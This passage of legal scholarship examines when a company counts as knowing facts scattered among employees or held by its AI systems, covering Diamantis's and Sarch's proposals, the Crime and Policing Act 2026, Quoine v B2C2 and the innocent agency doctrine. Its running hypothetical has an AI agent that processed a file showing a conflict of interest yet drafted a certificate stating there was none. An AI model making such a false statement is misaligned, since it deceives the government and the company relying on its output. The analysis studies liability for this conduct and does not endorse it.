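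His solution is to attribute some conclusions and not others. A company would know whatever any employee knows in the course of the job, plus any conclusion that is not too distant from what its employees collectively know. Distance depends on who is reasoning as well as on the number of logical steps. Most adults add two and three at once, while a six-year-old may have to count on his fingers. For companies, Diamantis measures distance by two things:

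- Effort is what it would cost this company to design, set up and run a system that gathers the scattered facts and puts an employee in a position to draw the conclusion.
- Obviousness is the proportion of comparable companies, judged by features such as size and industry, that already have systems capable of drawing a similar conclusion.

The easier and more obvious a conclusion is, the more readily a court should treat the company as knowing it. Diamantis calls this a functional account because the result varies with the company and the information. He thinks it would also improve incentives. Under respondeat superior, a company benefits from leaving information scattered, while the permissive doctrine pushes companies to keep spending on compliance after the cost exceeds the benefit to society. Under his test, a company would have reason to install cheap, widely used systems. As technology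 such as AI made compliance cheaper, companies would count as knowing more.

It is hard to say whether this is still a test of knowledge or the negligence standard that Hagemann and Grinstein complained about, under another name. Diamantis recognizes this problem and sets a stricter test than ordinary reasonableness. A large majority of similar companies must have been able to make the connection with relatively little effort. It would not be enough that most of them would have made it.

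He also compares his test with trials of doctors and other experts. When a doctor denies having realised that a patient had an advanced infection, other doctors testify about whether the redness and swelling would have made the infection obvious. The more obvious the conclusion, the less jurors will believe the denial. In the doctor's trial, obviousness is evidence of what she was thinking, and if she really missed the infection, she was only negligent. But in the company's case, everyone may agree that no employee drew the conclusion, and then its obviousness is not evidence that anyone did.

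Diamantis answers that the law already counts some states of mind, such as wilful blindness, as knowledge because they are as blameworthy as knowledge. If companies have no minds of their own, all corporate knowledge is attributed in this way. That justifies attributing some state of mind to them, but it does not establish that a company that fails to do what nearly all its competitors do cheaply is as blameworthy as one that knows the truth. Such a failure sounds more like gross negligence.

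Under the effort factor, a company could also count as knowing less because it has neglected its compliance systems for years. Diamantis says that a company with less sophisticated systems will need more effort to draw a conclusion, much as a beginner needs more effort to solve an equation. The obviousness factor counts against the company if its competitors have done better, but not if the whole industry is equally careless. Diamantis would have regulators raise standards in such an industry by other means.

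He admits that the test would cost more to apply than existing rules and make results harder to predict. Expert witnesses would have to testify about compliance systems, and someone would have to decide how distant is too distant. He leaves that to policymakers, although he expects courts would in practice mostly decide it case by case.

### Adding up only when managers block information

Sarch (2024), in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*, would make the doctrine depend on why employees' knowledge stayed separate. In his example, Big Oil Corp sends a regulator a report that misstates a plant's emissions. Alice, in one team, knows that the report can be true only if some other claim is true. Betty, in another team, knows that this other claim is false. To make his abstract example concrete, suppose Alice knows that the plant could have met the reported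 level only by running its filters all year, and Betty knows that the filters were off in March. Together they could work out that the report is wrong, but they never discuss it.

If the teams did different work and nobody expected them to share what they knew, Sarch would not add up their knowledge. The false report is then nobody's fault, and he agrees with the critics that the company should not be guilty of knowing about it.

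He then changes the facts. The teams normally work together and often find legal problems that cost the company money. Management moves them to different buildings, gives one of them another large assignment, and sends out confusing instructions for finding data. It hopes they will stop discovering problems and that the company can deny knowing about any. The managers have no particular suspicion about the emissions report and may barely know it exists.

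Sarch's example shows that a manager who deliberately separates two departments does not always have a guilty mind of his own, so the doctrine may be needed more often than it seemed earlier. Wilful blindness requires suspicion of a particular fact, and the managers in the example have only a general wish that nobody should find anything.

A broad offence in English law would probably cover only some of these managers. Under section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting crimes, if he believes that one or more of them will be committed and that his act will help. A manager who vaguely expects his interference to lead to fraud would probably be guilty. Sarch's more careful manager, Sam, would probably escape liability because he believes that no one will commit fraud. He expects employees to make false statements,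 but he also expects his interference to keep them from realising that the statements are false. Sarch concedes that the Act is confusing enough to leave some doubt about how a court would treat Sam.

Sarch does not want to widen the offence to catch Sam, because a wider offence might also catch people who had done little wrong. A manager might separate two teams to end a personal conflict, and restrict data to comply with privacy law, while knowing that in a large company some false statement will probably slip through as a result. A wider offence might also miss some guilty people. If several managers each put up a small barrier, each might believe that the other barriers would do the damage and that his own made no difference.

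Sarch would leave the managers out of it and convict the company. Under his rule, knowledge that no individual had can count as the company's if one or more senior managers, acting for its benefit and within the scope of their jobs,

- interfered with the proper flow of information or with the company's decision-making procedures;
- intended to help the company avoid criminal liability, or were aware that they were doing so; and
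- knew, or should have known, that without the interference someone in the company would very likely have had the knowledge.

These conditions are meant to identify companies that are as blameworthy as if a senior manager had known the truth. They answer the critics' objection more directly than Diamantis's test does, because the company's guilt rests on something a person did wrong. Another advantage is that they match the exception American courts have left open for deliberate separation.

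The rule still relies partly on negligence, since a manager need only have been in a position where they "should have known" what would have happened without the interference. It also requires courts to examine managers' motives. Sarch opposes extending section 46 partly because asking whether a manager really wanted to avoid liability, or had some business or personal reason, would make the law uncertain. His own second condition raises much the same question. That condition is somewhat easier to satisfy, because awareness is enough, and a mistake would convict a company rather than a person.

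### Whether English law already allows it

Sarch argued that English courts could adopt his rule without new legislation. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation was guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager "commits a relevant offence" while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. On a strict reading, one manager must do the forbidden act and have the whole guilty mind. The separate offence of failing to prevent fraud also requires an individual to have committed a fraud, so it does not help. Sarch proposed a wider reading, on which a manager can also commit an offence through others by arranging for its elements to be spread among them.

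Sarch's main argument is that the strict reading would make the law narrower than it was before 2023. Under the older identification doctrine, he says, the directing mind could have the guilty state of mind while a subordinate performed the act. In the Tesco case, the assistant performed the act and the manager was allegedly careless. Sarch finds no sign in the judgment that this division would have prevented liability if the manager had been senior enough. Parliament wanted to bring more people within the rule, so it probably did not mean to remove this route to liability.

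That is a good argument against the strict reading, but it does not establish Sarch's own reading. The older cases combine one person's complete guilty mind with another person's act, whereas Sarch wants to assemble a guilty mind from several people, none of whom has a complete one. An English court could easily accept the first kind of combination without accepting the second.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1999)*, a case about manslaughter by gross negligence, also goes against Sarch's view. The court said it would "reject the suggestion that aggregation has any proper role to play". Sarch replies that the court was applying the old doctrine, which recognised very few people as directing minds, and that Parliament has since let juries in corporate manslaughter cases consider attitudes and practices across the whole organisation. But that reform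 could also be read as a sign that Parliament says so when it wants a company judged as a whole. Sarch claims only that the wider reading is available if judges will give weight to the statute's purpose, and he suggests that prosecutors try it in a test case.

Any such test would now concern a different provision, because section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced sections 196 to 198 of the 2023 Act on 29 June 2026 (Chambers, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*). The senior manager rule now applies to any offence under the law of England and Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland (Wallace, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). The definition of a senior manager has not widened (Withers, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). It covers people who play a significant role in decisions about how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, or who actually manage those activities, whatever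 their job title. A company's compliance procedures are not a defence (Osborne Clarke, *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability*, 2026).

The new section still requires that a senior manager commit an offence, so Sarch's argument about what "commits" means also applies to it. His wider reading would previously have introduced aggregation only for a list of economic crimes, but it would now do so for every offence that requires knowledge. A court might think such a large change should come from Parliament, which extended the rule in 2026 but kept the same basic model.

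### The false certificate under the narrower rules

The certificate example leaves out the facts needed to apply Diamantis's test. Anyone who has both A's certificate and B's information can easily see that the certificate is false. The expense is in bringing the two together. If most government contractors keep a shared register of conflicts that staff check before signing, and this company could have set one up cheaply, a court could hold that the company knew the certificate was false. If B's information was buried in years of correspondence, and few contractors had any way of finding it, the company would not have known. The company would be even less likely to count as knowing in the version where a colleague's spouse owned shares in a holding company, unless contractors routinely pay lawyers to check for such things.

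Sarch would acquit the company on the original facts because A and B worked in different departments, nobody had blocked communication between them, and nothing suggests they would normally have shared what they knew. The result would change if the departments had reviewed certificates together until a senior manager stopped the reviews because they kept revealing problems. This holds even if the manager had never heard of this contractor.

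The table shows whether the company would count as knowing that the certificate was false, assuming that A and B both learned what they knew at work.

| Facts | Permissive adding up | Diamantis | Sarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one blocked information; a register is cheap and nearly all similar companies have one | Yes | Yes | No |
| No one blocked information; a register is costly and rare | Yes | No | No |
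| A senior manager stopped joint reviews to keep the company out of trouble; few similar companies hold them | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| A senior manager stopped joint reviews only to comply with privacy law; a lawful register is cheap and common | Yes | Yes | No |

The two narrower rules can therefore give opposite answers. Diamantis compares the company with its peers and does not need to find a culprit, while Sarch requires a blameworthy manager, whatever other companies do. Sarch's rule is easier to defend as criminal law because it convicts only where somebody tried to shield the company or knew he was doing so. But it does not cover the companies that worried Diamantis in his earlier work, where communication decayed without anyone planning it.

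Neither rule establishes the willfulness that the federal offence also requires. English fraud raises a similar problem because it also requires an intent to make a gain or cause a loss, and Sarch's rule supplies only the missing knowledge. In the certificate example, A may well have wanted the company to keep its government work, but that does not mean A wanted to deceive anyone.

Sarch's conditions could also apply to the AI agent that drafted the certificate. A senior manager who barred the agent from all contractor files to stop it from raising awkward questions would be interfering with the flow of information just as much as one who moved A and B to different buildings.

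## Whether a company knows what its AI system holds

In the certificate example, the AI agent that drafted the false certificate had already processed a file showing the conflict of interest. As courts have stated it, the collective knowledge doctrine adds up only what employees know, so it leaves out that file. This matters little as long as employee B also knows of the conflict. But if there were no B and the file were the company's only trace of the conflict, the company would have known the certificate was false only if a court may count what the agent stored, retrieved or worked out.

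### Minds that extend into notebooks and servers

Diamantis (2020) argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information stored on their servers and "intend" decisions their automated systems reach. He uses the extended mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a mind includes any system that helps enough with thinking, for example by aiding recall. A person's mind could then include a card index or a calculator.

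The best-known argument for the thesis comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to store facts that other people would remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and sets off. As Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) explain in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, if Otto had recalled the address from memory, nobody would hesitate to count it among his beliefs. The notebook explains his behaviour just as well, so it is hard to see why it should count for less. According to jacmullen's newsletter essay *Otto’s Dystopian Notebook*, for a record to count, Clark and Chalmers required that it be reliably present and easy to consult, and that the user trust it and be its author.

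A company's AI system may meet the first two conditions better than any notebook. The trust condition is more of a problem. A company that tells its staff to check everything the agent produces relies on it less than Otto relies on his notebook, so by this condition it would know less than a company that accepts the agent's output unchecked. The company may also fail the authorship condition, since the file may have come from the contractor.

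The argument also applies poorly to the certificate. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it explains where he walks, but the file about the conflict explains nothing the company did. The company would have issued the same certificate if the file had been empty, just as Otto's notebook would not affect where he walked if he never read the address in it.

Diamantis's legal proposal depends more on a comparison with human staff than on the notebook. *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* proposes that a company that uses algorithms to fill employee roles should have the same mental states, in law, as a company whose employees show the same patterns of behaviour. For this to apply, the algorithm must be doing an employee's job, and the behaviour must be of a kind that would reveal the mental state if people had produced it. One of his examples is a bank whose algorithm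 trades on important non-public information. If a jury would infer knowledge from the same trades by a human trader, it should infer that the bank knew.

The comparison with a human drafter extends to intent. This goes further than the courts that refused to combine employees' intentions, but it avoids one of their difficulties, because a single system made the decision and so there are no conflicting intentions to reconcile. The comparison can mislead, though. A human drafter who wrote "no conflict" just after reading the file would probably be lying, but a language model might make the same omission through a kind of slip that people rarely make. A pattern would be better evidence, such as fifty false certificates, all for the company's most valuable contracts, which would suggest that the company was acting knowingly.

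Diamantis supports the change mainly because companies now have an incentive to replace staff with software, perhaps before the software is ready. Respondeat superior already covers an employee who designs an algorithm to break the law, and it may cover careless design where the offence requires only recklessness or negligence. It does not cover a system that taught itself a harmful method while everyone involved was innocent, so a company can reduce its legal risk by replacing staff. Equal treatment would remove that advantage.

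### Algorithms as employees

In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) later asked the more basic question of when an algorithm's action counts as the company's act at all. He answers that the company must have substantial control over the algorithm and claim substantial benefits from it. The signs of control are that the company designed the algorithm and can monitor, modify, override or shut it down. He thinks either test alone would be too broad. A social media company controls its platform even when a user uses it to commit a crime, and a business benefits from a search engine it cannot change.

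He applies the test to two deaths. Uber designed, monitored and modified the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, and could stop or override it, so under his test Uber itself ran her over. Wanda Holbrook died in 2015 when a robot at a car-parts plant entered an area where it should not have been. Her employer benefited from the robot but does not seem to have designed it, and may have had no power to modify or stop it. If another company had those powers, it would be a more suitable defendant.

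The test is vague, and Diamantis accepts that disputes about it would be expensive. He prefers it to a fixed list of powers because companies would divide up the listed powers on paper while keeping real control.

The 2021 test covers only acts, so a prosecutor would still need to prove Uber's state of mind. Diamantis (2022) goes further in *Employed Algorithms*, arguing that a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits from it, and should then be liable for the algorithm's criminal or civil harms as if it were a human employee. This does not fully resolve offences that require knowledge, because respondeat superior attributes an employee's mental state to the company, and Diamantis himself holds that algorithms have no mental states. A court would still need something like his earlier comparison with human behaviour to decide what the company knew.

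In the post *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady, a law student, objects that AI systems are not like employees. An employee may depart from the company's plans, but Brady sees an AI system as an extension of them. Brady would include AI systems in the collective whose knowledge courts add up. The idea that an AI system extends the company's plans fits a system the company builds for its own use. It fits a rented general-purpose model less well, because the company can monitor, instruct and switch off the model but did not design it and usually cannot retrain it.

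### A formula for what a company knows

None of these proposals settles how readily available information must be before the company counts as knowing it. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a formula. The idea is that a company knows a fact if it has some procedure that would establish the fact cheaply and reliably enough. A typical procedure searches the company's documents, has a language model summarise what the search found, and then checks the summary. Each procedure gets a score:

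score = [1 / (1 + T/τ)] × (1 − ε)

- T is the expected cost of running the procedure, in time or in queries.
- τ is a reference time chosen to suit the context. The first factor is close to 1 when T is much smaller than τ, and falls to one half when they are equal.
- ε is the total error rate. It combines the chance that the search fails, the chance that the model misstates what it found, and the chance that the check gets it wrong. If these errors are independent, 1 − ε is the chance that all three steps go right.

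The organisational knowledge metric is the score, from 0 to 1, of the best procedure available to the company. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which depends on the applicable legal standard.

Perrier would require a company to test the procedure on fresh cases rather than assume a low error rate. The company would then use a cautious upper limit in the calculation instead of the error rate it observed. At 95 percent confidence, one of his formulas adds about 4 percentage points to an error rate measured on 1,000 cases and about 12 points to one measured on 100. If a procedure failed in 5 percent of its tests, the calculation would therefore use about 9 percent for 1,000 cases or about 17 percent for 100.

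Suppose the company in the certificate example could have its agent search the contractor's file for conflicts, and the search and a check take two minutes. The reference time is ten minutes and the threshold is 0.7. After testing, the company estimates error rates of 5 percent for the search, 3 percent for the summary and 2 percent for the check. The chance that all three are correct is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.90. The time factor is 1 / (1 + 2/10), or about 0.83. Multiplying the two gives about 0.75, which is above the threshold, so the company counts as knowing about the conflict. A clerk who read the whole file would need three hours and make an error 1 percent of the time, for a score of only 0.05, but only the best procedure counts.

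The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Agent's search | Clerk's reading | Does the company know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The search fails 15 percent of the time | 0.67 | 0.05 | No |
| The reference time is five minutes | 0.65 | 0.03 | No |
| The reference time is eight hours | 0.90 | 0.72 | Yes, even without the agent |

The score depends heavily on the reference time, and the formula gives no way to choose it. Perrier's own simulation has the same weakness. He compared two imaginary companies with the same 62 documents, one using keyword search and the other an AI system. On one task, both found the right answer. The keyword search took a simulated 5.90 seconds and scored 0.63, while the AI system took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. With a threshold of 0.7, only the company using AI counted as knowing the fact. Those scores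 fit a reference time of ten seconds. A court seems unlikely to accept that a company didn't know a fact because finding it would have taken six seconds.

A system with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alerts. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 contractors have conflicts of interest, and its system detects 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will raise 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so each alert has only a 16 percent chance of being right. Ignoring such an alert may be careless or even reckless, but the alert alone does not give the company knowledge of a conflict.

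The formula is easier to defend as a measure of what a company should have known than of what it knew. Perrier says that a company has actual knowledge only if it ran the procedure. If it had a good procedure but did not run it, he calls its knowledge constructive. Wilful blindness requires a deliberate decision to avoid an easy and reliable check. A high score alone is therefore not enough for an offence that requires actual knowledge. It is closer to the principle in the old trucking cases that a company knows of a violation if it had the means to detect it.

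### The programmer's knowledge in Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a civil case about contracts made by software, the Singapore Court of Appeal asked what the software's programmer knew. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's trading software sold cryptocurrency at prices far from its market value. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the prices and that B2C2's programmer knew of such mistakes or should have known. If so, the law of unilateral mistake might have released those traders from the contracts. But no human at B2C2 was thinking about these trades when the software made them.

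The majority rejected Quoine's defence. It asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and had acted to take advantage of the mistake. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the programmer's knowledge was relevant from the time of programming until the contract was made. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. Quoine relied on an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", which the programmer sent the morning after the trades. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the email showed at most what the programmer thought after the trades.

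The courts' reason for looking to the programmer's knowledge limits how far the decision applies. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes the trial judge as saying that the relevant knowledge had to be that of the person responsible for making the software work as it did, not that of whoever switched it on. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the majority on appeal relied on the fact that such an algorithm generally does only what its programmer has told it to do. The algorithm was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output.

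Nobody wrote the certificate agent's behaviour in that sense. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. The developer's engineers shaped the model but have never heard of this contractor. Employee A gave the agent its task but did not know what was in the file. The people closest to the programmer's role therefore did not know about the conflict.

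The court's choice of period is more useful. If a manager learned in September that the agent was leaving conflicts out of certificates and let it keep drafting them in October, a court could consider that knowledge even though the manager wrote none of the software. The manager would know that the agent tended to omit conflicts, but not that any particular certificate was false. That may be enough for recklessness. Constructive knowledge could help Quoine in a contract dispute, but a crime of knowingly making a false statement normally requires more.

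### Too little knowledge or too much

A critic may say that a file in a log is only information. Diamantis himself distinguishes having several sums of money in front of you from knowing their total. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), which reports an experiment on moral judgment, considers the possibility that an AI system can be said to "calculate" or "predict" but not to "believe" or "know". If knowledge requires belief and software has no beliefs, the AI system has no knowledge for a court to add to what employees know.

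The objection is strongest for files that the agent merely stored, which are like unread letters in a cabinet. It is weaker if the agent retrieved the relevant page while drafting the certificate. It is weaker still if the agent wrote in its working notes that the contractor belonged to the finance director's sister and that this was a conflict, because the system has then put the facts together and stated the conclusion. Perrier warns that it is often unclear whether a model's written reasoning contributes to its decisions, so such a note would not prove why the agent left the conflict out. But it would be much better evidence of corporate knowledge than the file alone.

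Diamantis can also reply that he only wants the law to treat companies "as if" they know things, so he does not need to show that software has beliefs. But a court would still need a reason to punish the company as severely as a person who really knew.

The opposite worry is that AI search will make companies know too much. In Perrier's simulation, the time needed for keyword search rose from about 6 seconds for 60 documents to more than 100 seconds for 1,000, while the AI search barely slowed. As search becomes faster, the first factor in the formula approaches 1 for every stored fact. A company with a reliable index would then count as knowing almost everything in its archive, including facts that no employee had read. A federal court in Pennsylvania feared this kind of burden when it refused to treat a company as knowing whatever its newest recruit knew, but the burden would now cover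 every document as well.

Perrier would apply the formula only to legally relevant facts and vary the threshold with the context. This gives limited protection, because a prosecutor can usually identify the relevant fact only after something has gone wrong. The formula measures how long it takes to answer a question, but not whether anyone would think to ask it. A company with ten million emails may be able to learn in two seconds whether a particular driver was ill, but nobody will search for that without a reason. A court could set a better limit by counting stored information as knowledge only when the company's own transaction raised the question. The certificate raised the question of a conflict, because it required the company to state whether it had one.

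This limit would keep corporate knowledge within reasonable bounds, but it would also turn the rule into a duty to search before making a statement. Breaching such a duty is normally negligence, so the critics' complaint about adding up employees' knowledge would apply too.

Companies might also respond by keeping fewer records. They could delete the agent's logs, leave awkward folders out of its index, or forbid it to summarise certain files. Perrier would treat disabling an index or hiding documents from company-wide searches as evidence of wilful blindness. That approach works if somebody suspected a particular fact. Sarch's rule could also cover senior managers who had no particular suspicion but hoped to keep the company out of trouble. Neither approach would cover a company that deleted logs after thirty days only to save money or protect privacy.

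Perrier's formula also discourages companies from testing their search systems, because careful testing creates the evidence a prosecutor needs to show that the system was reliable, while a company that never tests has no measured error rate. Perrier suggests that using an untested system for important decisions could be reckless, but recklessness is not enough when the offence requires knowledge. Diamantis's comparison with human employees is less exposed to this problem because it depends on what the company did, not on whether the company measured its own software.

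### The false certificate with the agent's file

The table compares the results for the certificate, assuming that a court is willing to add up knowledge within the company.

| What happened | Agent's file not counted | Agent's file counted |
|---|---|---|
| B knew of the conflict, and the agent had retrieved the page showing it | The company knew, through A and B | The company knew, and B's knowledge may be unnecessary |
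| Only the file showed the conflict, and the agent never opened it | It did not know | It knew only if everything searchable counts |
| Only the file showed the conflict, and the agent retrieved the page but drew no conclusion | It did not know | Doubtful |
| Only the file showed the conflict, and the agent noted it but drafted the certificate anyway | It did not know | It knew |

Counting the file as company knowledge answers one of the American courts' objections. The D.C. Circuit objected to combining knowledge held by officials who had never been in contact. Here, a single system handled both the certificate and the information that made it false, so the court would not have to assume that two departments had talked. The agent's work also affects Diamantis's effort test, because connecting the two facts takes very little effort when one system has already processed both.

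However, the agent's file does not establish that the company acted willfully. Diamantis would compare the agent with a human drafter. If an employee had noted the conflict and then written that there was none, a jury could conclude that the employee meant to deceive the government and had used A to do it. Drawing the same conclusion about the agent would let a court convict the company even though everyone working there had been honest.

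## Acting through an innocent agent: the rule and its critics

In one version of the certificate example, employee B removes the contractor's file so that A will sign a false statement. B has the whole guilty mind, but A makes the statement. The rule of innocent agency treats A's act as B's own.

### The rule and the poisoning cases

A defendant, D, is guilty through another person when the following steps are met:

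1. D has the state of mind that the offence requires.
2. D brings about an act by someone else.
3. That person is not guilty, either because they lacked the required state of mind or because the law treats them as incapable of crime, as it does young children.
4. The law treats the act as D's own, so D is guilty as the perpetrator and not just as a helper.

The usual illustration is *Michael*, an English murder case of 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and put the bottle away. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, an official guide for practitioners, explains that the law imputes the boy's act to the mother, who intended the death and is therefore guilty of murder. This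 is so even though she never asked the boy to do anything and the nurse did not give the drug as she had asked.

Most early English cases were poisonings in which the go-between was a child or did not know about the poison. In *Butt* (1884), a case closer to office work, a man gave his employer's bookkeeper false information, intending it to go into the books. The bookkeeper entered it in good faith, and the court convicted the man of falsifying accounts as if he had written the entry himself. On that reasoning, B is guilty of making the false statement that A signed.

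The go-between does not have to be human. The American textbook section *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability* gives the example of a man who trains his dog to bring him the neighbour's newspaper every morning. The man is the thief, and the dog is no more a perpetrator than a gun is. This example is one reason lawyers ask whether an AI system could also be a go-between.

### Why B is not simply an accomplice

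An accomplice's guilt depends on someone else's wrongdoing. If B had persuaded a colleague who knew the truth to sign the certificate, the colleague would have committed the offence and B would have been an accomplice. When A signs honestly, there is no guilty perpetrator and so, on the traditional view, no crime for B to be an accomplice to.

Alldridge (1990) argues in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* that this restriction explains why the doctrine exists. Until the late eighteenth century, English courts could not even indict an accessory before they had convicted the perpetrator. In a case like *Michael*, the judges could therefore convict the poisoner only as the killer, which meant treating the child's act as hers.

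In *Complicity, Cause, and Blame* (1985), the American scholar Sanford Kadish used the law of causation to explain the difference between accomplices and perpetrators. A person does not normally count as causing what someone else freely decides to do with full knowledge of the facts, because the other person's decision breaks the causal chain. In an example from Capps's *Accomplice Liability* (2020), Alice distracts Violet while Peter, whom Alice has paid, takes Violet's wallet. Peter chose to take it, so on Kadish's account only Peter commits the theft, and Alice is guilty because she helped him. If Peter instead programs a drone to take the wallet, he commits the theft himself, because the drone makes no choice.

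A deceived person is an intermediate case between the hired thief and the drone. Suppose Alice tells Peter that a wallet is hers and asks him to fetch it. Peter acts voluntarily, but he does not know that the wallet belongs to someone else, so his decision does not break the causal chain between Alice and the loss. This also explains why the go-between must lack fault or capacity. If he knows what he is doing and is free to refuse, the crime is his, and the law has to treat the person behind him as an accomplice.

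Capps disputes the rule about intervening choices. When the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Japan, her critics denied that the bombings were massacres. As far as Capps knows, nobody seriously replied that only the pilots had committed massacres. Capps concludes that people who act through willing helpers also commit the crime. If so, Alice is a thief whether she pays Peter or deceives him, and innocent agency needs no special explanation. But the example may show only that people blame whoever gives the orders. Accomplice liability already allows for such blame, since common law systems generally apply the same maximum sentence to accomplices and perpetrators.

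### Cogan and Leak

The most disputed application of the rule is the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), usually called Cogan and Leak. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have intercourse with Leak's wife. She did not consent, but Leak had led Cogan to think she did. The trial court convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it.

The House of Lords had just held in another case that a man who honestly believes a woman consents is not guilty of rape, even if his belief is unreasonable. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction but upheld Leak's. It reasoned that Leak's wife had been raped whatever Cogan believed, and that Leak, who knew she did not consent, had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

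The court also said that prosecutors could have charged Leak as the perpetrator, acting through Cogan. At the time, English law presumed that a wife consented to intercourse with her husband, so a husband living with his wife could not rape her by his own act. The court said that this presumption did not apply when he procured a drunken friend to have intercourse with her.

Critics have objected more to that remark than to the result. Alldridge points out that a charge against Leak as perpetrator would have had to state that he had intercourse with his wife without her consent. Leak had not done this, and if he had, it would not have been a crime under the law at the time.

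Lanham (1980), in *Accomplices, Principals and Causation*, finds three grounds in the judgment: that Leak caused the forbidden act, that he acted through an innocent agent, and that he aided and abetted. Some commentators accepted innocent agency. Others thought that nobody could commit an offence of bodily contact through another person, but that Leak could still be an accessory to the forbidden act. In 1978 the English scholar Glanville Williams thought that the instigator in such cases must, regrettably, go free. Lanham himself would convict Leak because he caused the act.

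### How statutes state the rule

Section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code applies to a person who has the required fault for every physical element of an offence and "procures conduct of another person". That conduct, alone or combined with the defendant's own, must be such that it would have been an offence if the defendant had engaged in it. The combination matters in fraud cases. If D posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends an unwitting helper to collect them, the section combines D's deception with the helper's obtaining of the goods.

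The Attorney-General's Department reads "procures" as requiring the defendant to cause the conduct. A passenger who secretly spikes a driver's drinks procures the offence of drunk driving, but one who openly plies the driver with drink only aids it, because the driver knows what he is drinking. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the go-between was innocent, which helps when it is unclear whether a courier knew what he was carrying.

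The section applies only if D would have committed an offence by doing the act personally, so it does not cover someone who is exempt from the offence. It would not have covered Leak. Nor would it cover an outsider who used threats to make a federal official abuse his office, since only an official can commit that offence.

The American federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), had a similar limit when Congress enacted it in 1948. It punished anyone who caused an act that would have been an offence "if directly performed by him". In 1951 Congress changed the last words to "by him or another" and required the defendant to cause the act wilfully. Federal appeals courts have since applied the statute to people who could not have committed the offence themselves. In *United States v. Smith* (1978), the son of a licensed gun dealer sold a firearm without making the record the law required of the dealer.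 The son was guilty of causing the failure, although he had no licence and the dealer did not know about the missing record.

The Supreme Court had already accepted the basic idea in *United States v. Giles* (1937). A bank teller hid shortages in his cash by holding back deposit slips, so a bookkeeper who never saw them made false entries in the ledger. An appeals court overturned the teller's conviction because he had not directed anyone to make the entries. The Supreme Court restored it, holding that he was as guilty as if he had made them himself. B did almost the same thing by removing the contractor's file. In the original certificate example, though, B hid nothing, so nobody wilfully caused A to make a false statement and the prosecution can charge no one under § 2(b).

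Under § 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a person is legally accountable for another's conduct if he causes "an innocent or irresponsible" person to engage in it and has the kind of culpability the offence requires. Under a separate provision, a defendant who could not commit the offence personally can still be guilty of it through someone else, unless that would be inconsistent with the purpose of exempting him.

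The most compact version of the rule is in section 25 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence himself or through another person. German lawyers call the second form indirect perpetration. According to Alldridge, German law also lets a court convict an accessory when the person who did the act cannot be convicted, provided the act itself was wrongful. German prosecutors therefore depend less on innocent agency than the judges in the poisoning cases did.

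### Offences that seem to require a personal act

The innocent-agent rule is easy to apply to murder, which is defined by its result, but harder to apply to perjury. Suppose D deceives a witness, who then gives false evidence under oath, believing it is true. The witness is not guilty, and D intended the falsehood, but perjury is committed by a witness under oath, and D took no oath. Kadish called such offences "nonproxyable", meaning that a person cannot commit them through someone else.

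The difficulty can come from the act or from a status that the offence requires. It sounds odd to say that someone who was never in prison escaped from it through another person. Bigamy depends on status, because only a married person can commit it. In *Participating in Crime* (2007), the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, gives the example of a bachelor who falsely persuades a married woman that her marriage is void and then goes through a wedding ceremony with her. The woman lacks the guilty mind for bigamy, and the bachelor does not meet the requirement of an existing marriage.

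Kadish regarded these limits as "wholly technical". The law would convict the bachelor as an accomplice if the woman knew the truth, and deceiving her hardly makes him less blameworthy. American drug cases support his point. In *Nigro v. United States* (1941), a doctor wrote an addict 500 prescriptions for morphine over two years, and the addict took them to various pharmacies. The doctor was charged with illegally selling drugs, although the pharmacists had sold them. The appeals court upheld the charge, reasoning that the doctor's guilt would otherwise depend on whether the addict happened to choose an honest pharmacist or a corrupt one.

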